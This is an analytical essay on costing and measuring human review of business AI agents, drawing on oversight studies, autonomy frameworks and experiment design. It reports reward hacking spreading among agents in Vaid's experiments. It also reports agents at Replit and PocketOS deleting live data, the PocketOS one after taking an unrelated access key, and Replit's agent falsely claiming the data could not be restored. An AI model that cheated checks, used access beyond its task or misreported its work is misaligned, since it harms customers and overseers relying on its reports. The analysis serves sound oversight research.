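f × d × L > c

This assumes that correcting a mistake costs nothing once the reviewer has found it, and that reviewers never reject good work. Review is less valuable if either assumption is false.

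Suppose the agent gets 5% of jobs wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of those, each missed error costs $400 and a review costs $12. Review prevents $16 of losses per job, so the firm keeps it. The firm then raises the agent's reasoning effort. In *CoworkerBench*, higher effort cut failures to act by 30% and failures to hold back by 10%, and the two cuts would lead this firm to opposite decisions:

| | Before | Failures fall by 10% | Failures fall by 30% |
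|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs the agent gets wrong | 5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Losses that review would prevent, per job | $16.00 | $14.40 | $11.20 |
| Decision | Keep review | Keep review | Drop review |
| Errors that reach customers | 1% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Although the agent now makes 30% fewer mistakes, 3.5 times as many reach customers because the firm no longer reviews its work. Dropping review saves the firm only 80 cents per job. With review, the improved agent would cost the firm $14.80 per job in reviews and missed errors, compared with $14.00 in errors without review.

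The firm stops reviewing once the failure rate falls below c / (d × L), which is 3.75% here. Small differences in the estimates can change the decision. If the failure rate fell by 23%, the low end of the benchmark's range, review would be worth $12.32, just enough for the firm to keep it.

The decision also depends on whether the firm counts its customers' losses. If each error costs the customer a further $100 that the firm has ignored, the full loss per error is $500. Reviewing the improved agent's work is then worth $14, which is more than the review costs, so the firm should have kept the review it dropped.

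### How well people find agents' mistakes

A detection rate of 80% may be too high. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could see the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots of the websites it visited. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

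The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy account of the steps may make reviewers less careful. However, participants saw each type of summary with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

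The third study was better controlled because the researchers balanced the tasks and their order across two displays. One was the ordinary log of the agent's steps, and the other added a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and links to the evidence for each. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

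The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The whole gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The new display seemed to help them find errors faster (230 seconds, against 271 with the ordinary log), but it also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (an average of 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6).

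If reviewers caught 54% of errors, review in the $400 example would prevent only $10.80 of losses per job, so a $12 review would lose money even before the agent improved. But participants took less than four minutes per answer, which costs about $2 at the average US wage. A quick review that catches 54% of errors would leave the firm nearly $9 better off per job, compared with $4 for the thorough one. But it would also let errors through on 2.3% of jobs instead of 1%, so the cheaper review may be worse for the firm's customers.

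These detection rates are only a rough guide to business use. The participants were checking answers to general questions they had no stake in, and a clerk who knows the suppliers might catch much more. But half of the answers in the third study were wrong, and a clerk who finds a mistake in only one invoice out of 20 may look less carefully. The agent used GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the second and third studies. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody has tested whether the remaining mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

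### An audit of purchasing records

Human attention has become a bottleneck even at Anthropic, so a firm would want to save it for the steps that need it most. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) propose using a firm's existing records to find those steps before it installs an agent. They used a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases, which follow each purchase from order to payment and contain about 1.6 million events.

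For each situation in the records, they counted what happened next. A situation combines the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice must match a record of delivered goods, the amount of money involved, and whether a person or a computer acted. Under their rule, the agent hands a step to a person if the records contain fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the amount is large, or if the next action is too hard to predict. They measure the last of these with Shannon entropy:

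H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of past cases in which action i came next. H is zero if the same action always follows, one bit if two actions are equally likely, and two bits if four are.

| Highest entropy allowed | Steps the agent may take alone | Cases it may complete alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% |

With the stricter limit, a firm could truthfully report that its agent takes more than half of all steps alone, even though people still handle some steps in 93% of cases. The share of cases the agent completes alone rises sharply at two bits because of a few common situations, such as just after an invoice arrives. In the most recent fifth of the records, these situations account for 13% of decisions, but at least one of them occurs in 69% of cases.

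Pal and Bhattacharya then tested a simulated agent that always chose the most common next action. It learned from the first 80% of cases and was tested on the remaining 50,347. With the limit at two bits, 64% of the actions it took alone matched what had happened. It handled 42% of cases without a person, but only 16% of all cases without either a person or a mismatch.

Tightening the limit from 2 to 1.5 bits raised the average number of human decisions per case from 2.26 to 3.02, and the share of cases in which the agent made no mismatched choice from 49.6% to 55.6%. If a human decision costs $5 more than an automated one, the firm pays an extra $3.80 per case to prevent mismatches in six cases out of 100. That is about $63 for each case it protects, so the tighter limit saves money only if a case with mismatches costs the firm more than that. Pal and Bhattacharya give a general version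 of this calculation, which sums the cost of automated decisions, the extra cost of human ones and a penalty for each wrong step.

The test also supports the claim that errors cluster. Multiplying the chances of success at each step predicted that 40.4% of cases would have no mismatch at the two-bit limit. The actual figure was 49.6%, even though the prediction slightly overestimated the accuracy of single steps. The researchers explain that once a case is on the routine path, it tends to stay there.

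The simulated agent wasn't a language model and couldn't read an email. The test also counted any departure from what the staff did as a mistake, even if the alternative was just as good. The 64% figure is therefore almost no use for predicting how Claude or GPT would perform. A reasoning model might also handle steps that look unpredictable in the records. For example, the recorded facts alone allow several decisions on the invoice with the £300 surcharge, but the buyer's email determines which one is right. The audit is most useful for finding where a firm's staff make varied decisions, which is where an agent needs testing.

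### How much of the work to review

The break-even rule treats review as all or nothing, but a firm can review part of the work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much it needs to review to reach a target for quality. If the agent gets a share s of the work right, and the firm reviews a share r of it and catches a share d of the errors there, the final share of correct work is s + (1 − s) × d × r. To reach a target p, the firm has to review at least:

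r = (p − s) / ((1 − s) × d)

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets 55% of its work right, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target is 80% correct, so the firm must review at least 85% of the work. If the required share is more than 100%, even reviewing everything will not reach the target, and the firm needs a better agent, a better reviewer or an easier task.

In the $400 example, the formula reduces review more gradually than the break-even rule does. Suppose the firm wants 98% of jobs to be right. It must review 75% of jobs with the original agent, which gets 95% right, and 54% after failures fall by 30%. The firm still saves staff time as the agent improves, but the share of jobs that reach customers with errors stays at 2% instead of rising to 3.5%. A firm that has promised its customers a certain standard would probably prefer the formula.

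Azevedo also warns of "masking", in which good reviewers hide a decline in the agent's own work. If the agent's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, the share of correct finished work falls only from 99% to 98%. A manager who looks only at finished work might give the agent more freedom just as it is getting worse. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction.

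The paper also estimates how long a system can run before people need to intervene. It takes the best quality the system can sustain, subtracts the target and an allowance for the complexity of the workflow, and divides the remainder by the rate at which quality declines. For example, if the remainder is one percentage point and quality declines by 0.1 points a month, people need to intervene after about ten months.

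Azevedo tested these formulas mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions, so their success shows that the mathematics is consistent, but not that it describes real firms. Even in the simulations, the formulas overestimated running time by about 20%. The closest thing to real data was a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. The formulas also treat every result as either right or wrong, and assume that reviewers always catch the same share of errors. That share would change if reviewers got tired, or trusted the agent more after a good month.

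The theory also assumes that agents' errors are independent, except when one agent passes faulty work to another. In one simulation, having several agents rely on the same source barely changed average quality, but when that source failed, the quality of the final result dropped by 29%.

### Mistakes that spread between agents

Agents can also learn bad practices from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

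When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A firm that tested each agent separately would have badly underestimated how often a team of them would cheat.

Catching the cheats offered only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, so seeing the rejected cheats may have had less effect than the 34% suggests. But when Vaid varied only the label, most agents did copy a cheat labelled as rejected. If a bookkeeping agent invents an order number to get an invoice accepted, the firm should probably correct the entry and also remove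 it from any records that other agents read.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far a single act of cheating could spread. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

A spreading error can be hard to see in an average. If 256 agents each have an independent 5% chance of making an error each day, about 13 will make one on a typical day. Five days with no errors followed by a day with 77 would give about the same average. A clerk who audits a sample on one of the error-free days would find nothing wrong.

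Cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments involved programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't show how often it would start or spread in an ordinary office.

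### Rare and expensive mistakes

Rare but very expensive mistakes are also easy to miss in averages. If 5% of jobs lose $400 each, routine errors cost the firm an average of $20 per job before any review. If one job in 10,000 also destroys $1 million worth of data, that adds an average of $100 per job but lowers the agent's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The firm would need about 30,000 jobs without such a loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, so an ordinary trial can't rule out this risk.

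In the best-known example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" intended to prevent changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work with the agent, so a long run without a disaster was poor evidence that the agent was safe.

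The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin restored it manually, but a user who believed the agent might have given up. The agent also said that it had panicked, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, TechTarget reports. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database, so its changes don't directly alter live data. Unlike better documents, this separation limits the damage even if the agent repeats the mistake.

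A similar deletion in April 2026 disrupted car rental firms across the United States. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, supplies the software they use to manage bookings. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It searched for another way in and found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed its holder to delete stored data. The agent used the key to delete what it took to be test data, but this wiped the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

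The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote within about 30 hours of the deletion and blamed both the maker of the coding tool and Railway, which hosted the data. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms the main facts: the agent found a long-lasting key and the system deleted the data immediately. Railway later recovered everything and now allows 48 hours to undo such deletions. The model was Anthropic's best at the time, and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions. Crane doesn't say how much reasoning effort the agent used, so the incident can't show whether more would have helped.

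PocketOS could have avoided the deletion by not giving the agent access to a key its task didn't require. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call this "least privilege" and list it separately from human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They note that the evidence is considerably more mature for some of the principles than for others.

### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

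A person can supervise an agent by approving each step in advance, watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong, or reviewing the finished result. None of these studies compares all three methods on the same tasks, but the cost of each method and the incidents suggest where each is useful.

Approving every step can stop a mistake before it does any harm, but it takes more time as the job gets longer. At 15 seconds per approval, a clerk would spend ten minutes approving a 40-step job, compared with less than four minutes for the final reviews in the third Magentic-UI study. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may also stop reading them carefully.

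Watching the agent requires fewer decisions, and experienced Claude Code users have moved towards it. But the person has to be paying attention at the right moment and understand what is about to happen. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a case in February 2026 where watching worked once and then failed. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website, and stopped it after noticing that it was creating far too many new resources. The file listing the existing resources was on Grigorev's old computer, and the agent had been working without it.

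Grigorev then supplied the file so the agent could identify the duplicates. The agent proposed a command that would delete everything on the list, and Grigorev let it run because it "looked logical". The list now included a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the platform, took 24 hours to restore the database.

Grigorev was also partly at fault. Claude had advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Because of this one incident, Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally, and the agent no longer acts autonomously in that part of the work.

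Reviewing finished work interrupts the agent least, and the reviewer can check a sample. It also lets people leave the agent running while they do something else, as participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do. It suits work that a person can still correct, such as a draft report or a ledger entry. It would not have prevented the data loss at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the data before anyone could review its work.

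A firm can combine the methods by choosing one for each action based on how easily it could undo that action. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, requiring approval only for actions that appeared irreversible would have meant about eight approvals per 1,000 actions. The invoice agent could search the mailbox and open orders freely, and a clerk could check a sample of its ledger entries every Friday. But a person would have to approve any payment to a new bank account, because the firm might never get the money back. The payment system should enforce that requirement, since a written instruction didn't stop the agent at PocketOS.

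## How to measure autonomy in a business

Before a firm lets its agent post ledger entries or pay suppliers without approval, it needs to know how independently the agent works and whether its work is correct. Published autonomy scales address only part of this, and they measure different things.

### Rating the user's role

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a guide to rating the risks of agents that firms build themselves, traces such scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which depend on what the user still has to do:

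| Level | User's role | How the invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for single steps, such as finding an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share out the invoices, and the clerk can take over the agent's at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the invoices and asks the clerk for advice, such as whether a surcharge looks reasonable |
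| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, such as for a payment to a new bank account |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything, and the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. In their framework, a developer could build any of the five levels with the same model and tools, and even a weak agent can do simple, well-defined work alone. The researchers accept that capability influences autonomy, but they don't want autonomy to rise automatically with each better model.

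Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, reply that capability limits which choices are sensible. They all work at ExxonMobil, which gives each agent one rating for what it can do and another for what it may do. The first rating sets a ceiling on the second, and the company uses a risk assessment to decide whether to set the second lower. One of its agents can find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but a person supervises it because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Another is capable of carrying out tasks under supervision but is only allowed to advise engineers on oil-field equipment, because installing the wrong part underground is irreversible.

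The two positions are compatible, because a developer can build an agent that acts alone whether or not it is good enough to do so. But the ceiling is a rough guide, because Zheng and colleagues base it on skills such as planning and combining tools, without requiring any particular success rate. An invoice agent that plans well but pays the wrong supplier one time in ten could still get their second-highest rating. An email sorter would get one of their lowest ratings, although it could safely run unattended for years.

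Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it first with no user, then with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, until it reaches a chosen success rate. This test doesn't separate the agent's ability from its design. An agent could fail the first round because it gets invoices wrong, or because its developers made it wait for an answer and there is no user to give one.

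### Rating code and documents

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents by reading their code instead of running them. They judge an agent's potential impact by the actions it can take and how tightly its environment confines it. They judge oversight by whether the agent's steps follow a fixed order, how often it consults a person and how easily people can see what it is doing. They grade each of these five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

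Three raters applied this method to ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Eight got the highest grade for actions because they could run any code, and seven got the highest grade for working without consulting a person. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions it was only 0.30, which is a serious weakness because the actions available to an agent largely determine how much damage it can do.

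Code inspection is cheap, can't cause an accident, and is a good way to find out what a firm has actually permitted. But it can't show whether anyone reads the logs or how carefully a clerk approves payments. Even an AutoGen agent set to consult a person at every step may continue after a delay if nobody answers.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user-role levels to 30 products as of the end of 2025. It used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and didn't test how the agents behaved. Thirteen of the products are platforms for automating business work. When a customer designs an agent on one of these, the platform's AI usually helps at level 1 or 2. Once the agent is running, it often works at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by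 default, but customers can set them to run in the background at level 5.

This finding compares two different activities, designing an agent and running it, so the higher level isn't evidence that agents improved or that customers came to trust them. The ratings also describe the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, and many customers may choose a more restricted one. Some of the plainer facts in the Index may be more useful to a buyer. For example, four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop the agent.

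Other researchers define autonomy differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex task on which an agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold, which is closer to a time horizon than to a user's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how much control people give up to them. An agent that reliably processes complex invoices but needs approval for every payment would have high autonomy by the first definition and low autonomy by the second.

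### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose a firm gives its agent 100 invoices at low effort and 100 similar ones at high effort, with these invented results:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for help | 20 | 8 |
| Finishes alone | 80 | 92 |
| Finishes alone and gets right | 76 | 74 |
| Silent failures | 4 | 18 |

At high effort, the agent's verified unaided completion fell from 76% to 74%, and its silent failures rose from four to 18. Its requests for help also fell by 60%, so a manager who measured autonomy by counting interventions would conclude that the agent had become more autonomous. In a real trial of this size, the two-point fall could easily be due to chance, but the rise in silent failures would be very unlikely to be.

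The extra failures can outweigh the benefit even if each one costs little. If the clerk takes five minutes to answer each request, 12 fewer requests save an hour, worth $33.54 at the average US wage. The 14 additional silent failures outweigh that saving if they cost more than about $2.40 each.

A score that combines several numbers can still leave out errors. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, combines how often an agent acts on its own initiative with how rarely it consults anyone. Neither part counts errors, so if an agent consulted people less often and its initiative stayed the same, its score would rise even if it made more errors.

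*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a more informative measure, a curve showing the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions. In that paper, an intervention is a person approving an action that a security policy would otherwise block, but a firm could count other kinds of help in the same way. With no interventions allowed, the invoice agent scores 76% at low effort and 74% at high effort. With one allowed, and assuming each request for help leads to a correct result, the scores are 96% and 82%, so with a clerk's help the agent gets 14 more invoices right in every hundred at low effort than at high effort.

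### What makes a measure valid

The count of interventions misleads the manager because it changes for reasons unrelated to how well the agent works alone. It therefore has low construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. For that paper, a team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Most benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

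Their advice to benchmark designers also applies to a firm. If what it wants to measure has several parts, the firm should measure each one separately, which is a reason to distinguish ability, permission and practice. It should also separate out unrelated difficulties. For example, an agent may work out the right amount for an invoice but fail because the ledger requires a different date format, and more reasoning about surcharges would not fix that. The test invoices should be a random sample of the firm's work, because an existing set of tidy examples would make the agent look better than it is.

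A firm can then check whether its measures capture what they are meant to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks. Measures of the same thing should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). If the firm's figure for unaided ability correlates more strongly with the number of approvals it has switched off than with the accuracy of the work, the figure mostly measures what the model is permitted to do. The firm can also test predictive validity by checking whether the kinds of invoice that scored well this quarter need few corrections next quarter.

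### Six measures and how they mislead

A firm could cover ability, permission and practice with six measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Verified unaided completion | Tasks that the agent finishes without intervention and an independent check finds correct, divided by all assigned tasks |
| Interventions by reason | Interventions per 100 tasks, sorted into missing information, corrections, required approvals, missing access and changes of mind |
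| Consistency | The share of tasks the agent gets right on all of five repeated runs (pass^5) |
| Silent failures weighted by harm | The estimated loss from wrong results that the agent reported as finished, per 100 tasks |
| Human minutes per accepted result | Staff time spent on briefing, answering, approving, reviewing and repairing, divided by the number of results the firm accepts |
| Permissions granted | A list of the actions the agent may take without approval, with any spending limits and whether the firm can undo each action |

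A team can raise verified unaided completion by giving the agent easier work or by cancelling tasks that are going badly. The firm should record each task when it assigns it and count every one, including any it later cancels. The check on whether a task is complete must also be independent, because agents are poor judges of their own work.

The number of interventions can fall because the agent has started guessing, because staff write longer instructions at the start, or because a clerk corrects the ledger without telling the agent. Sorting interventions by reason helps a firm decide whether to change the agent's access, instructions or effort setting.

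To measure consistency, the firm should repeat the runs on a copy of its systems, so that it doesn't pay the same invoice five times. Instead of pass^5, Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, so an agent that gets every invoice wrong would be rated perfectly consistent. Pass^5 avoids this because it counts only successes.

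Anyone who copies a formula from the literature should first try it on a few simple cases. Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper. The version of the formula that Lassiter and Bent reproduce gives four successes in five the same score as two in five.

A firm that checks less work will find fewer silent failures, so it should check a random sample of finished work and scale up the result. If a check of one invoice in ten finds three silent failures, the best estimate of the total is 30. Silent failures are also difficult to weight by severity. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of an agent's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. On that scale, losing a $1 million database counts only four times as much as a trivial slip. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of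 agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A firm should therefore estimate the damage in money where it can, and report the worst single failure beside the total. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

A firm that accepts bad work will record fewer human minutes per accepted result. In the example above, if each request takes five minutes and nobody notices the silent failures, the clerk spends 1.0 minute per accepted invoice at low effort and 0.4 at high effort. If each silent failure later takes half an hour to fix, the figures rise to 2.2 and 5.8 minutes. The firm therefore has to measure for long enough to include repairs, and include the time other departments spend.

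A firm should list an agent's permissions from its actual system settings, because these may differ from the written policy. They did at PocketOS, where the agent found a key that let it delete everything. For each action, the list should show whether a person must approve it and whether anyone can undo it, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats as separate questions.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. If processing an invoice involves five such decisions and one needs approval, the ratio is 20%. A team could halve that to 10% by describing the same work as ten decisions, so the ratio can't replace a list of the decisions themselves.

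### An experiment on live work

None of these measures shows by itself whether reasoning caused a change. To find out, a firm could randomly assign the model's effort setting during ordinary work. For example, software could give each incoming invoice an equal chance of low or high effort, randomizing routine and disputed invoices separately so that both settings get a similar mix.

The firm would keep everything except reasoning the same for both groups. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes an agent's behaviour as the joint result of the model, harness, tools and environment, so a change to any of them during the trial could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Permissions must also stay the same, with both groups still needing approval for anything the firm can't undo.

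Neither the clerks who answer the agent's questions nor the graders should know which setting the agent is using. A long delay might reveal the setting, so the software could release all results at fixed times. The graders would work out the correct ledger entry from the order, the contract and the emails before looking at the agent's entry. They wouldn't see the agent's explanation, since a tidy account can make reviewers less careful. Two people would grade some of the same invoices to show how often graders disagree.

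Each invoice would count towards the setting it was assigned, even if the agent crashed or a clerk took over. Otherwise the firm might drop more of the difficult invoices from one group than from the other.

Assigning invoices one at a time works only if the agent's runs don't affect each other. If the agent keeps notes on each supplier, or reads entries from its earlier runs, a mistake at low effort could spread to the high-effort group. The firm would then have to assign all of a supplier's invoices to the same effort setting and keep the two groups' notes separate.

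In the second stage, the firm would vary permissions as well. For actions it can easily undo, such as ledger entries, it would randomly decide whether the agent needs approval. This gives four groups:

| | Approval for each ledger entry | No approval for ledger entries |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | A | B |
| High effort | C | D |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of more reasoning under tight control, and comparing B with D measures its effect when the agent can act. If human minutes fall about equally from A to B and from C to D but hardly change with more reasoning, the time saving comes from the wider permission. If silent failures cause much larger losses in B than in D, more reasoning makes the wider permission safer.

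Random assignment still wouldn't show whether managers give more freedom to an agent that does better work. To test that, the firm could ask managers which actions they would allow, show each manager the results of a randomly chosen group without saying which group it was, and ask again. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that firms demand more reliability as they grant more autonomy, so it would also make sense to set the required standard before anyone sees the results.

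### How many tasks the experiment needs

Bean and colleagues ask benchmark designers to justify their sample size, and a firm should do the same before it starts. A standard approximation is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²

Here p and r are the true rates at the two effort settings, and n is the number of tasks needed at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

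| Outcome | Low effort | High effort | Tasks per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified unaided completion | 76% | 81% | About 1,050 |
| Silent failures | 4% | 2% | About 1,140 |
| Serious errors | 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

A department that handles 2,500 invoices a month could measure the first two outcomes in a month, but measuring serious errors would take more than three years. If it assigned whole suppliers rather than individual invoices, it would need about three times as many invoices to measure the first two outcomes, assuming 20 invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same supplier. Detecting whether the effect of effort depends on permission takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

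The firm can measure rare errors by recreating the dangerous situation in a copy of its systems. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 comes from a fraudster who asks for payment to a new account. The firm could plant 300 such invoices at each setting. If the agent pays six of them, its failure rate is 2%, which implies about one fraudulent payment per 100,000 ordinary invoices. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the planted invoices resemble real fraud, and the test covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

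### Changes in tasks and models

Random assignment gives both settings a similar mix of tasks, but the result still depends on that mix. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. Suppose high effort raises the rate of verified unaided completion by ten percentage points on disputed invoices but has no effect on routine ones. If a fifth of the invoices are disputed, the average gain is two points. If the firm moves most routine invoices to ordinary software, so that disputed invoices make up four-fifths of the agent's work, the gain rises to eight points without any change in the agent. The firm should therefore report results for each kind of invoice separately and use a fixed mix when comparing months.

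Model updates can distort the results of a trial that runs for months. The firm should use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one. If it has to switch, it should compare low and high effort only among invoices that the same version handled. Feng and colleagues are similarly strict in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

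The firm could test each new version on a few hundred old invoices with known answers before using it. The engineers who write the agent's prompts shouldn't see these invoices, because they might adjust the prompts until the agent passes that particular set. After the trial, the firm could keep assigning a random 5% of suitable invoices to the setting it didn't choose. At 2,500 invoices a month, that is about 125, which is too few to detect a small change quickly but enough to notice within a few months if an update has made the other setting much better.
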